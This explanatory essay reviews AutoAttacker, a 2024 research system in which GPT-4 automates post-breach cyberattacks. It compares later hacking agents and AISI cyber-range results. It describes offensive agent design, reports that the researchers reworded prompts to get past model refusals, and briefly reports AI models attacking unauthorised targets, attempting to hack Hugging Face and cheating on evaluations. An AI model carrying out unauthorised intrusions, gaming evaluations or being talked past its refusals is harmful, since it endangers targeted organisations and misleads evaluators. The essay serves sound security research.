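# AutoAttacker: a 2024 test of whether language models can automate the later steps of a cyberattack

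## What AutoAttacker is and how it chooses its next step

AutoAttacker is a research system that uses a large language model to carry out the steps of a cyberattack that follow an intruder's first entry into a network. Jiacen Xu and seven co-authors at the University of California, Irvine and Microsoft described it in a preprint in March 2024. They tested it on a small simulated company network of isolated virtual machines and got their best results with OpenAI's GPT-4. The tasks ranged from writing a file on a Windows computer to taking control of the server that manages the network's user accounts.

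Security researchers call this later part of an attack post-breach. By early 2024, several groups had shown that language models could help with the earlier part by drafting phishing emails or writing malware, but post-breach work was still manual. The intruder has to look around, find passwords, and move from one compromised machine to others in the same network (lateral movement), choosing each step based on what the last command returned. When a person does this at a terminal, it is called a hands-on-keyboard attack.

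Ordinary software had automated only parts of the job. Happe, Kaplan and Cito (2023), in *LLMs as Hackers*, point out that the scripts testers use to list a Linux machine's weaknesses follow fixed rules. These scripts can fail when a program is installed in an unusual folder, and they cannot recognize a password in a stored email. Metasploit, a widely used toolkit of ready-made attacks, had a module that launched attacks automatically. Its developers retired the module in 2011, partly because it damaged the systems it ran against.

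Xu's team feared that language models would fill this gap for criminals, and that attacks on organisations, then rare and led by experts, would become frequent and need no expertise. The team also saw defensive uses. Companies pay for penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on their own systems to find weaknesses, but the red teams that run them are short of people. An automated attacker could help those teams do more, and could show defenders what automated intrusions look like before criminals start carrying them out. The team drew on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' goals and techniques, for its tasks.

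### The systems that came before

Other agents of this kind came before AutoAttacker. An agent is a language model that acts in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again. In 2023 Happe and Cito connected GPT-3.5 to a vulnerable Linux machine in about the simplest way possible. The model proposed a command, and a program ran it and returned the output. A later version, built with Kaplan, added separate prompts for analysing results and keeping a list of known facts. Both versions dealt only with privilege escalation, the step from an ordinary account to an administrator's. Xu's team noted that GPT-4 failed half of the 16 test cases when no human tester supplied hints.

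*PentestGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) was more ambitious. It began by testing language models on their own against 13 practice targets, divided into 182 sub-tasks. The models used tools and interpreted their output well, but they forgot earlier discoveries and focused too much on the most recent ones. PentestGPT therefore splits the work among three modules. A reasoning module keeps a tree of everything tried and still to try, a generation module turns the chosen branch into specific operations, and a parsing module condenses long tool output. Using GPT-4, this scaffold (the software around a model that prompts it and handles its output) finished 138 of the sub-tasks, compared with 87 for GPT-4 alone, but neither solved any of the hard targets.

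Deng and colleagues also tested PentestGPT on ten current machines from HackTheBox, a training site for penetration testers, at a total cost of $131.50. Their introduction says it solved four, the figure that Xu's team repeats. However, their results table shows five machines solved, four easy and one medium, and gives the total as six. The standard was lenient, since a machine counted as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeded.

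For Xu's team, the bigger shortcoming was that PentestGPT needed a person to carry out its suggestions by typing the commands and pasting the results back. This turned out to be fairly easy to fix. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024), a study of defences against attacking agents, describes a version with one added component that converts PentestGPT's suggestions into commands and runs them, without changing how it plans. Using GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, the modified system broke into three "very easy" HackTheBox machines in 28 of 30 undefended runs. According to Help Net Security's *PentestGPT* (2026), the current release of PentestGPT drives a commercial coding agent and has no human in the loop.

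Removing the go-between was thus the less distinctive part of AutoAttacker. Xu's team claimed two other advances over all these systems: AutoAttacker could carry an attack from one machine to another, and it could reuse steps that had worked in earlier tasks. Much of the design supports this reuse.

### What counts as a task

The attacker in the team's scenario either controls one machine in a company network already or can at least communicate with one. The network has weaknesses that a competent human could exploit; antivirus software, for instance, is switched off. Within that setting the team defines a task as a pair:

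t = (env, obj)

Here *env* summarizes the victim's environment and what the attacker can do at the start, and *obj* is the attacker's objective. An objective qualifies only if the victim's environment shows whether the attacker achieved it.

One example is the pass-the-hash task. Windows stores passwords in a scrambled form called hashes, and in some settings an intruder who has copied an administrator's hash can log in with it without learning the password. Here, *env* records that the attacker already has remote control of one Windows 10 machine. The objective is access to the domain controller, the server that manages accounts for the whole network. The team can check success by looking for a file the attacker left in the administrator's folder on that server.

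A solution is then a chain:

Sol = {c₀(o₀), a₀, c₁(o₁), a₁, …, cₙ(oₙ), aₙ | t = (env, obj)}

Each *o* is an observation, the raw text that a machine returns. Each *c* is a situation, which summarises the observations so far, and each *a* is the action taken in that situation. The model therefore picks its next step from a summary of what happened rather than from the full record.

The model receives its objective as text, and the team wrote two kinds. A detailed objective lists the individual steps and warns about likely mistakes. An abstract objective is shorter and leaves out most of the steps. In the pass-the-hash example, the detailed text starts with gaining higher privileges and obtaining the right hash, while the abstract text assumes the hash has already been obtained. The abstract text still names the technique and the tool component to use, which is why Happe and colleagues remark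 that even this version describes the task in some detail. People dispute whether an attack given so much help can be called automatic. AutoAttacker uses the abstract objective by default, and the detailed one is for a variant that has no memory of past tasks.

### One round of the loop

In each interaction round, the system chooses an action, runs it and reads the result. Three of the system's four modules (the summarizer, the planner and the navigator) are prompts to the same language model, so each round takes three queries.

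The summarizer runs first. It gives the model the existing summary and the newest output, asks for a short updated summary, and attaches the list of actions taken so far. In the first round, a brief description of the environment replaces the output. Summaries are needed because the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, is limited. The GPT-4 version in these tests had room for 8,192 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), or very roughly 6,000 English words, and the GPT-3.5 version had half that. Output from security tools can fill that space quickly. The drawback of summarizing is that the planner doesn't receive any details the summary leaves out.

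The planner then prompts the model for the next action. The prompt contains the objective, the situation, rules for the format of the answer and a few examples. The answer must have three parts: a sentence or two of reasoning about what to do and why, a label for the type of command, and the command itself. One of the permitted labels means that the task is complete and serves as the stop signal.

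The strict format is needed because a program executes the answer. If the answer contains a stray remark or two commands run together on one line, the program will send them to the machine without correcting them, as a human tester would. GPT-4 sometimes broke the format rules even when the prompt stated them in capital letters, so the team added a checker, written in ordinary code, that repairs the most common mistakes before anything runs. The models' usage policies also normally lead them to refuse requests for attack commands, so the team worded its prompts to get past the refusals.

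Before running the command, AutoAttacker checks whether something similar has worked before. It does this through the experience manager, which stores past successful actions. The store is meant to help with long attacks, where one failed step can break the whole chain. If an attack needs ten steps and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of working, the whole attack succeeds only about 35 per cent of the time. The team therefore had AutoAttacker practise on short tasks before it tried long ones. The five basic Windows tasks were writing a file, gaining higher privileges, stealing credentials, uploading a file and running a script. The experience manager stored the actions that worked so that AutoAttacker could reuse them in longer attacks.

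The store can outgrow the context window as well, so the system cannot simply show the model everything in it. It retrieves a few relevant entries, an approach known as retrieval-augmented generation. A separate OpenAI model turns the reasoning part of each stored action into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. The planner's new reasoning gets the same treatment. The experience manager then ranks the stored entries by cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two lists of numbers, pictured as arrows, point the same way:

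cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The score is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. For the arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3), that is 24 / 25, or 0.96. Arrows pointing in the same direction score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0.

In the team's example, the planner's new reasoning is that system-level privileges are now needed. Three related entries in the store score 0.87, 0.87 and 0.84. They match despite their different wording (one mentions attempting to get system access, another escalating privileges) because the embedding reflects meaning more than shared words. All three contain the same command, so if these are the entries passed on, the store contributes only one distinct suggestion.

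Deng and colleagues had considered a similar store for PentestGPT but decided against relying on it. They found that outputs from security tools tend to differ only in small details, so a similarity search often returned the wrong result. AutoAttacker partly avoids this problem by comparing short, plain-English statements of purpose rather than tool output.

The last module, the navigator, receives the planner's new proposal and the three most similar past actions. It gives the model all four options, along with the situation, and prompts it to choose the best one by number. The team had tried classical planning algorithms for this choice but found them unsatisfactory in such a messy environment. The navigator runs the chosen command on the target, and the output becomes the summarizer's input for the next round.

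The loop ends when the navigator determines that the task is complete or after 30 rounds. The navigator determines completion from the model's output, so failing to detect it is a handicap even for a model that writes good individual commands. The preprint's pseudocode reverses the test for the 30-round limit, so a program that followed it literally would report failure before taking any action.

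### A wrong name and its correction

In one of the harder tasks, the loop recovers from a mistake. The target is a Linux machine with a known flaw in Log4j, a common logging program, and Metasploit has a component that exploits it. GPT-4 refers to that component by a plausible but nonexistent name. Language models often produce such plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations.

Metasploit returns an error. The model's next response suggests that the component may not be installed or that the name may be wrong, and proposes searching the toolkit's catalogue. The search returns four entries, the model picks one that fits the flaw, and the attack continues. The invented name adds two rounds to the attack, one for the failed request and one for the search.

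The attack recovered because of a clear error message, but not every mistake produces one. In another task, GPT-4 tended to use a tool that would usually return the hash of an empty password. That output looks like success, so it would give GPT-4 no reason to look for something better.

### Code and publication

Xu's team does not appear to have released AutoAttacker's code. They could not share it when the *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* researchers asked for it in 2024, but indicated that they might release it later. *AutoPentest* (2025), a paper on another penetration-testing agent, lists AutoAttacker as not open source. Happe and colleagues, in a journal paper accepted in October 2025, found only example prompts and no source code. The system's demonstration page, also titled *AutoAttacker*, has a summary and screen recordings.

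No conference or journal appears to have published the preprint. In August 2025, Jiacen Xu's page on dblp, a standard computer science bibliography, listed it only under informal publications. A second bibliography page under the same name also lists it only as a preprint.

The team reset every virtual machine at the start of each task, but Happe and colleagues observe that the preprint does not make clear whether the team also emptied the experience manager, and the missing code leaves this question open. In the pseudocode, AutoAttacker adds a finished task's actions to the experience manager, and the team ran each task three times. If the stored actions carried over between runs, AutoAttacker could have looked up the steps from its first attempt during its second.

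## What the tests measured and how the models differed

Xu's team built its own benchmark of 14 tasks because Happe's covered only privilege escalation on Linux, and PentestGPT's relied on hacking puzzles whose attacks and setup the team found poorly specified. To choose the tasks, the team went through the techniques in ATT&CK, preferred those with a ready-made attack in a toolkit such as Metasploit, and discussed the selection with several red-team experts.

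Five of the tasks are the basic Windows ones that AutoAttacker practises on. The other nine are complex, which the team defines as needing more than one attack technique. Four involve Windows machines: copying the hashes of a machine's accounts, passing a hash to reach the domain controller, encrypting the victim's files as ransomware does, and getting remote control through a malicious archive file. The team lists the remaining five as Linux tasks: scanning for a MySQL database, copying the hash of its main password, exploiting the Log4j flaw, adding the attacker's own login key to a machine, and getting remote control through a malicious program.

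The labels are only a rough guide to difficulty. The MySQL scan is labeled complex, but GPT-4 finished it in about four rounds, no more than a typical basic task took. Some of the 14 tasks also fall outside the post-breach stage, since the scan is reconnaissance and the malicious archive and program are ways of getting in.

Happe and Cito (2025), in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, a survey of 19 papers on hacking agents, ask whether writing and uploading files belong in a security benchmark. They also rate AutoAttacker's benchmark as coarsely documented, which makes it hard for others to rebuild. They class it as single-host because its tasks target individual machines, even though the team had built a network. That label seems wrong for the pass-the-hash task, which crosses between machines, but it suits most of the others.

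The test network consisted of virtual machines on a single Windows 10 computer. One machine was the attacker's, and the targets were Windows 10 and 11 machines, a Windows server acting as domain controller, and two Ubuntu Linux machines, one running a 2012 release. None of the virtual machines had internet access, and only the host computer exchanged messages with the language models. In tasks set after a break-in, the attacker started with remote control of a victim machine.

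The team tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2, which Meta had released for anyone to download. It ran each GPT model three times on each task at each of three settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is (0 is the least random). Each run counted only as a success or a failure, so one that failed at the last step scored the same as one that failed at the first.

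In this main test, the planner received the detailed objective, which is used with the variant that has no experience manager, so the doubt about whether stored actions carried over between runs probably doesn't affect the main results. A bigger problem is that the team reported no baseline on the 14 tasks, either from a human tester or from an earlier system such as PentestGPT, so it's hard to know how difficult the tasks were.

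### The results

GPT-4 succeeded in 41 of 42 runs at temperature 0 and in 39 of 42 at each of 0.5 and 1.0. GPT-3.5 succeeded in six runs at temperature 0 and five at each of the higher temperatures. Neither Llama 2 model completed any task. The tests used models from early 2024, and current models have long surpassed all four.

GPT-4 failed three times on Log4j, twice on copying Windows hashes and twice on adding a login key. Log4j may have had the most failures because the flaw became public in December 2021, after GPT-4's training data ended, which the team dates to September 2021. The model may have had to guess the name of the component that exploits the flaw.

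The team describes these results more favorably than its own table supports. It writes that GPT-4 succeeded in every attempt at every task at temperature 0, but the table shows two successes in three attempts at the Log4j task. It also writes that GPT-4 finished every task within 15 rounds, but the ransomware task averaged 17, 18 and 21 rounds at the three temperatures.

The round counts also look slightly better than they should, because they seem to exclude failed runs. The Log4j average at temperature 0 is 11.5, which is possible for two whole numbers but not for three. If the failed run used all 30 rounds, including it would raise the average to nearly 18.

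### Why the weaker models failed

GPT-3.5 completed only three of the tasks. Across all temperatures, it finished the MySQL scan in eight of nine runs, gained higher privileges in seven, and wrote a file in one.

Writing a file was harder than taking over a computer, probably because Metasploit automates most of the steps for gaining privileges, while writing a file requires the model to keep track of which environment it is in. An attacker's connection can lead to Metasploit's own remote session or to the Windows command line, and each accepts different commands. GPT-3.5 missed signs that it had switched from one to the other, and then issued commands that were invalid there. It also had trouble recognizing when a task was finished, and sometimes abandoned the required answer format after an error.

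The Llama 2 models did worse in every respect. Most of the smaller model's answers did not follow the required format, so the program could not continue. The larger one did not follow an instruction to switch to the Windows command line and kept sending Windows commands to the remote session. Both lacked accurate knowledge of the attack tools. All four models refused most plain requests for attack help, but the team's wording got past the refusals in all four, so refusals do not explain the ranking.

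Some of these failures reflect a poor fit between model and scaffold more than a lack of hacking knowledge. A model that produces the right command but wraps it in a stray sentence fails, as does one that can't produce the right command at all. The team didn't score partial progress, so the success rates don't distinguish between these failures.

### What three runs can establish

Three runs are very few for judging a single task. A system that succeeds half the time will pass all three with probability

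0.5³ = 0.125

or 12.5 per cent. To find the lowest success rate that three out of three makes implausible, using the customary 5 per cent threshold, solve p³ = 0.05. The answer is about 0.37. A perfect score on one task is therefore compatible with a system that fails more often than it succeeds.

When runs at different temperatures are pooled, GPT-4 succeeded in all nine attempts on 11 of the 14 tasks. If temperature makes little difference to those tasks, the same calculation raises the lowest plausible success rate on each to about 72 per cent. The overall total of 41 successes in 42 runs is stronger evidence, because a system that succeeded half the time on every task would almost never do that well. GPT-4 therefore clearly outperformed the other models, but its reliability on any particular attack is fairly uncertain.

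Scores of zero should also be read with caution, because GPT-3.5 may have been capable of some of the 11 tasks it never solved. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), an evaluation of small coding agents, points out that a model with a one-in-ten chance of solving a task will fail eight runs in a row 43 per cent of the time. For nine runs, the number GPT-3.5 had at each task, the figure is 39 per cent.

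Xu's team says that GPT-4 did worse at higher temperatures because it tended to try new commands instead of following its instructions. The failure counts alone barely support this. GPT-4 failed once in 42 runs at temperature 0 and three times in 42 runs at 0.5. If four failures were distributed at random across those runs, a split at least that uneven would occur about 62 per cent of the time. The team's observations are better evidence. At higher temperatures, GPT-4 didn't use the tool it had been told to use for copying hashes, and instead chose one that usually returns the hash of an empty password.

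Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't make the runs identical. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) reports that repeated runs differ even with the same inputs and a fixed random seed. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) traces the problem to tiny differences in hardware arithmetic, which can change one word and then everything after it, and finds that the effect compounds over many turns. AutoAttacker makes three queries per round, so a 17-round ransomware attack takes about 51 queries, and runs can diverge at any of them.

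Small samples were normal in this field and to some extent still are. The median in Happe and Cito's survey was five runs per model. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026), a study of agents on hacking puzzles, also ran each task three times, though it specifies that the runs shared no memory. More runs would fix only part of the problem. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) treats repeated attempts, tasks and scenarios as separate sources of uncertainty, and more repeats can't make up for a narrow choice of tasks. Xu's team acknowledges that its 14 tasks cover a small part of ATT&CK.

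### Testing the modules

The team switched off the experience manager and the summarizer in turn to find out how much each contributes. It ran this test only on the ransomware attack, with GPT-4 at temperature 0.

| Experience manager | Summarizer | Objective | Successes | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | abstract | 3 of 3 | 7 |
| off | on | abstract | 0 of 3 | – |
| off | on | detailed | 3 of 3 | 15 |
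| on | off | abstract | 1 of 3 | 10 |
| off | off | detailed | 2 of 3 | 15 |

With the abstract objective and the summarizer on, AutoAttacker succeeded in all three runs that used the experience manager and in none of the three that didn't. This is the largest difference possible with three runs per condition, but it is only suggestive. If the experience manager had no effect and three of the six runs were going to succeed anyway, there would still be a 1 in 20 chance that all three successes were in the runs that used it.

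The result is still plausible because the store held actions from seven related tasks that AutoAttacker had already carried out, including uploading a file and running a script, which are steps in a ransomware attack. With the store switched off, the detailed objective supplied the missing steps and the success rate returned to three of three. Stored actions and written instructions therefore seem to give the model the same information.

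The last row deserves more attention than the team gives it. With both modules off, GPT-4 was working in something close to the bare loop that Happe and Cito had built in 2023, and with detailed instructions it still succeeded twice in three tries. For that kind of objective, then, the test gives little sign that the extra machinery was needed. The team did not test the experience manager together with the detailed objective, so the drop from 15 rounds to 7 reflects two changes at once. (The 15 is itself a bit soft. What appears to be the same configuration averaged 17 rounds in the main test.)

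### Does stored experience save money?

The team also presents the experience manager as a way to cut costs. The ransomware attack cost $1.70 in GPT-4 charges with the experience manager and the abstract objective, compared with $4.04 with the detailed objective and no experience manager.

Filling the store also costs money. The ransomware attack draws on seven preparatory tasks: the five basic ones, plus copying hashes and passing the hash. By the team's figures, these cost $8.23 in total. At a saving of $2.34 per attack, the store would recover that cost on the fourth ransomware attack.

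That is a strict way of counting, because two of the seven are attacks that a tester might want to run anyway. If the tester instead runs all three complex tasks in the chain once, the total cost is $9.93 with the store, including practice on the basic tasks, and $9.30 with detailed objectives and no practice. Running the three tasks a second time requires no further practice, so the store becomes cheaper, at $16.58 for both runs against $18.60. These sums leave out the time a person spends writing detailed instructions, which could easily matter more than a few dollars of model charges.

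Almost all of the saving comes from the ransomware task. Copying hashes took nine rounds either way and cost $1.71 with the store and $1.77 without. Passing the hash took nine rounds with the store instead of 14, but its cost fell only from $3.49 to $3.24.

### Comparison with another test of the same models

Happe, Kaplan and Cito's privilege-escalation study is a useful check on the ranking. Its figures changed considerably between versions as the researchers added newer models and revised the test cases, so it matters which version a comparison uses.

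The early version tested the same three model families as Xu's team, on 13 Linux test cases. With no hints and a limit of 20 rounds, GPT-4 solved between 23 and 38 per cent of the cases, depending on how the scaffold kept track of earlier output. GPT-3.5 solved 15 per cent, and a Llama 2 variant solved one case, or 8 per cent. The models ranked in the same order as in AutoAttacker, but GPT-4 scored far below 98 per cent.

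Much of that gap probably comes from how much the teams told the models. Xu's team gave GPT-4 the steps, whereas in Happe's unaided runs it had to find the weakness itself. When Happe's team added one general hint per case, GPT-4's score rose to 62 per cent.

The version accepted in October 2025 has 12 cases, a limit of 60 rounds for most runs, and newer models. GPT-4-Turbo solved 33 to 66 per cent of the cases without hints, and a professional penetration tester solved 75 per cent. GPT-3.5-Turbo solved 16 per cent and the larger Llama 3 model up to 25 per cent, whereas GPT-3.5 had outperformed the Llama models in the earlier version. But the gap between these two scores is only one case, and Happe and Cito list only one run per case for this study.

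This later version also gives some independent support to AutoAttacker's use of summaries. Replacing the full command history with a summary raised GPT-4-Turbo's score from four cases to eight, but it didn't change GPT-3.5-Turbo's score and lowered the larger Llama 3 model's from three cases to one. Happe's team found that GPT-4-Turbo's summaries included ideas for what to attack next as well as facts, so some of the planning took place during summarization.

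## Does the result show that a language model can run an intrusion by itself?

*AutoAttacker* concludes that GPT-4 could carry out post-breach attacks with "limited or no human involvement". The tests support this in a narrow sense, because nobody typed commands or corrected the model once a run had started. GPT-4 had to read raw output from several kinds of machine, pick out the details it needed and recover from its own mistakes. The instructions alone can't explain GPT-4's success, because GPT-3.5 received the same ones and failed 11 of the 14 tasks in every attempt.

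The team also expected better models to do more, given how far GPT-4 had outperformed GPT-3.5. That forecast has held up well. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that models can complete. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a February estimate that this time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and reports that two newer models then far exceeded the trend.

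Critics can reply that the system carried out a human plan against a target that could not resist. The team had built the network, so it knew the route and could write much of the plan into the detailed objective for the pass-the-hash task. That objective names the account to target, the tool that extracts the hash and the component that uses it, and it includes a warning to check the output carefully for the right hash. The model still has to get the commands right, but it doesn't have to find the network's weaknesses or choose an attack.

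Even the shorter abstract objective includes the method. The team also did some of the planning for the runs that used stored actions, by deciding which practice tasks should come before each complex attack. Without the written steps or the stored actions, GPT-4 never completed the ransomware task.

Xu's team concedes part of this, acknowledging that a detailed objective contains a lot of information, which it says is why the attack still succeeded twice with both modules switched off. The team also says that it set up the victim machines to be insecure, as earlier studies had done, and that a well-protected network might require different tools because security products generally detect and block Metasploit. This last point fits poorly with the team's own task list, which rates each attack from 1 to 3 for its chance of evading antivirus software and similar measures. Eight of the 14 attacks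 have the top rating, but the tests could not check any of the ratings because antivirus was switched off.

AutoAttacker's results show that GPT-4 could carry out an intrusion plan on an undefended network, but they provide little evidence of whether it could have devised the plan. Later experiments with newer models test planning more directly.

### Who supplies the plan?

*Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026), a study conducted for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, varied how much planning help the agent received. The test used an isolated Windows network run through Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing a company's accounts and machines. The agent began with a foothold on one workstation and had to read a protected file elsewhere.

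The researchers compared three setups. In the first, the agent received an expert plan with a fixed list of tasks and a test of success for each. In the second, it received the goal and some background facts about the network, and wrote its own task list. In the third, which was fully autonomous, it received only the goal and a description of its starting point, so it had to explore the network before planning anything. In all three, a second copy of the same model judged whether each task was complete.

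The simpler of two scenarios produced these scores, in tasks completed out of tasks listed:

| Model | Expert plan | Model's own plan | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 19 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 13 | 2 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 of 9 | 2 of 10 | – |

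GPT-5.1 is the critics' best example. Although it was much stronger than GPT-4, it completed fewer than half of the tasks when it wrote its own plan and only a fifth when fully autonomous. It completed every task when given an expert's plan, a setup close to AutoAttacker's main test, in which a person had written out the steps.

However, each score is the best of several runs, so typical performance was presumably worse. The task lists also differ. Models given an expert plan all worked through the same nine tasks, but in the other two arrangements the model wrote its own list, and a model that divides the job into many easy tasks can score well without getting far. Working autonomously, Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of its 20 tasks but never got into the target. Opus 4.5, working from its own plan, failed to obtain the administrator's credentials but found another way in and read the protected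 file. Reporting whether each agent read the file would have been more informative than these fractions.

GPT-5.1's first and last scores also come from tests that differ in two ways, because the fully autonomous arrangement removes both the background facts and the plan.

Gemini and DeepSeek stalled early even with the expert's list of tasks, though DeepSeek's trouble came partly from errors at the company hosting it. In the harder scenario, which required several moves between machines, no model finished the expert's ten tasks. The two Claude models completed six and GPT-5.1 completed five, compared with three of 16 when GPT-5.1 was fully autonomous. Mamun and colleagues conclude that carrying out and checking the steps is often harder than thinking of them. Agents retried failed commands with trivial changes, or continued as if they had a password they had never obtained.

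This weakens the critics' argument. If execution is the harder part, AutoAttacker tested something substantial even though people wrote the plan. Someone could also write a plan once and run it many times. But a plan works only on networks that have the weaknesses its author expected, and finding those weaknesses is a large part of a human intruder's job.

By 2026 there was also at least one case in which the model alone came up with the plan. AISI disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 pursued an attack on real people and organisations that no one had authorised.

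### Does the model or the scaffold do the work?

An agent's competence can also come from the software around the model. The clearest evidence for this is in *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Carnegie Mellon University and the AI company Anthropic. The team first built MHBench, a set of 40 simulated company networks with 22 to 50 machines each. One replicates the network at Equifax, the credit agency that lost data from 48 databases in a 2017 breach. The attacker has to steal data in ten of the networks and gain full control of key machines in the other 30.

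The researchers found that existing agents failed at this almost completely. In two networks they examined closely, 47 to 90 per cent of a simple agent's commands had nothing to do with the goal, depending on the model. Other commands were relevant but wrong.

In Incalmo, the system researchers built in response, the model chooses a general task instead of writing commands. The five tasks are scanning a network, moving to another machine, gaining higher privileges, searching for information and copying data out. Ordinary code written by the researchers then carries out the chosen task. Other programs keep a record of the network and work out which routes are open, and the model can look up both.

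With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, Incalmo reached a key asset in 37 of the 40 networks. The best competing system, using the same model, did so in 3. The researchers had built that competitor themselves, using a plain command line and a prompt written with an expert at a model developer. It had done better than the published systems in a preliminary test on ten networks.

The standard for success was generous, since capturing one key asset in one of five trials was enough. Incalmo succeeded in all five trials on 28 networks but captured every key asset on only nine, even with the five trials combined. The gap between the two systems is still far too large to be due to luck.

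Further tests traced the gap to Incalmo's general tasks and coded programs. When the researchers removed the five general tasks and left the model to choose from 19 narrower ones, such as reading a file, each of the ten models tested failed in all ten networks. Claude Sonnet 3.5, which was doing the planning, also failed in all three networks tested when copies of it replaced the coded programs, although it could succeed when a model replaced only one of them. A small model using Incalmo took data from every database in the Equifax network, while the larger Sonnet 4, working from a plain command line, got data from only one.

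For models of that generation, much of the ability to carry out an attack came from code that people had written. AutoAttacker relied partly on such code. GPT-4 wrote the commands itself, but many of them called ready-made Metasploit components that do several steps at once.

Singer and colleagues' table of earlier systems lists AutoAttacker as semi-automated and tested on single machines, whereas Xu's comparison table lists it as needing no human involvement and attacking across machines. "Semi-automated" is fair if writing out the steps counts as human involvement. Happe and Cito's survey also labels AutoAttacker "single-host."

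AISI's tests suggest otherwise. The institute measures models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising or measuring attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines in four sections and requires 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. AISI describes no library of coded attack steps like Incalmo's, so the models seem to have written the commands themselves.

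In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI reported that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two, because equally capable models would show a gap at least that large about 37 per cent of the time. The newer version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts.

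In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report, a review by an international panel of experts, judged that AI systems could not yet reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks on their own. These results overtook that judgement within a few months. A success rate of six in ten may still fall short of "reliably", but an attacker who can try again doesn't need a much higher one.

The models achieved this partly through much larger token budgets. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. An AutoAttacker run could last 30 rounds of three queries each, which would have used less than 0.75 million tokens even if every query had filled GPT-4's context window. AISI expects budgets above 100 million tokens to raise scores further.

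The ability has also spread beyond the leading American companies. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed reported that Kimi K3 finished "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. Moonshot has since released the model for others to run on their own machines.

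AISI appears to have published no newer range scores in autumn 2026. The summer's scores probably understate what is now possible, because the models kept improving. Anthropic described Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the strongest on cyber tasks of any models it had released by then. AISI also reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so a finished run is better evidence if someone has checked how the model finished it.

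The Incalmo and range results are broadly compatible, since they came from different networks and different generations of models. Good scaffolding can make up for a weak model even if a strong model doesn't need it. In 2025, Happe and Cito tested an autonomous prototype on a practice Active Directory network. The test assumed the attacker was already inside, and the prototype took over user accounts. By mid-2026 the best models could go much further, and it was hard to argue that the scaffold deserved most of the credit.

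### Does the target fight back?

The critics have a stronger case here, because none of these tests put an agent against defenders who were trying to stop it. Xu's team had switched off antivirus software. MHBench has no defenders, which Singer and colleagues list as a limitation. The network in *Autonomous Adversary* did have security software running on its machines, but the first task in the simpler expert plan is to turn it off. In one run, the agents needed four attempts to do this because their commands were badly formed and they lacked permission, but they then continued undisturbed.

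AISI's ranges have no active defenders either, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI says it therefore cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Similarly, the official verdict on Kimi K3, quoted by The Decoder, is only that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own "when directed to do so and given initial network access".

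Defences matter so much because these agents work by trial and error. In one of the runs that Mamun and colleagues describe, an agent needed nine attempts to complete a single task. On an undefended network, a failed attempt costs only time and tokens. On a monitored one, each could alert somebody. Suppose that every command carries an independent chance *q* of giving the intruder away. The chance of staying hidden through *n* commands is then

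(1 − q)ⁿ

If *q* is 2 per cent, an invented figure, and alerts are independent of each other, which real ones aren't, an agent that issues 17 commands, as AutoAttacker did in a typical ransomware run, stays hidden about 71 per cent of the time. That falls to about 11 per cent for an agent that issues 108 commands, as the plain command-line agent did in one MHBench network. The calculation illustrates why a success rate from an undefended range can't simply be applied to a defended one.

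The true value of *q* could be quite low, since detection systems often fail to raise an alarm. AISI had agents search for weaknesses in a copy of its research platform that had the same detection systems as the original. One basic commercial alerting system didn't flag any of the agents' activity as a security event. However, the agents were only searching for configuration mistakes, which is much less than a full intrusion.

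In July 2026, The Decoder reported that OpenAI models had tried to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Hugging Face fended them off with real effort and some help from its own AI models. A single case can't establish a success rate, but it suggests that an active defender changes the outcome.

### An experiment that would settle the dispute

Existing studies can't easily resolve the three disagreements because each study changes several things at once. A better experiment would keep the model and the network fixed and vary three conditions separately: whether the agent receives written steps or only a goal, whether it has a library of coded attack tasks or only a command line, and whether defenders are watching and able to respond. AutoAttacker's main test covers roughly one of the eight possible combinations, with written steps, a command line and no defenders.

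The people who write the steps should not have built the network, so that they have to find its weaknesses as a real attacker would. The results should include every run, even the unsuccessful ones. Success should mean reaching one specified asset before the defenders shut the intruder out. A human red team should attack the same network to show how difficult it is to breach.

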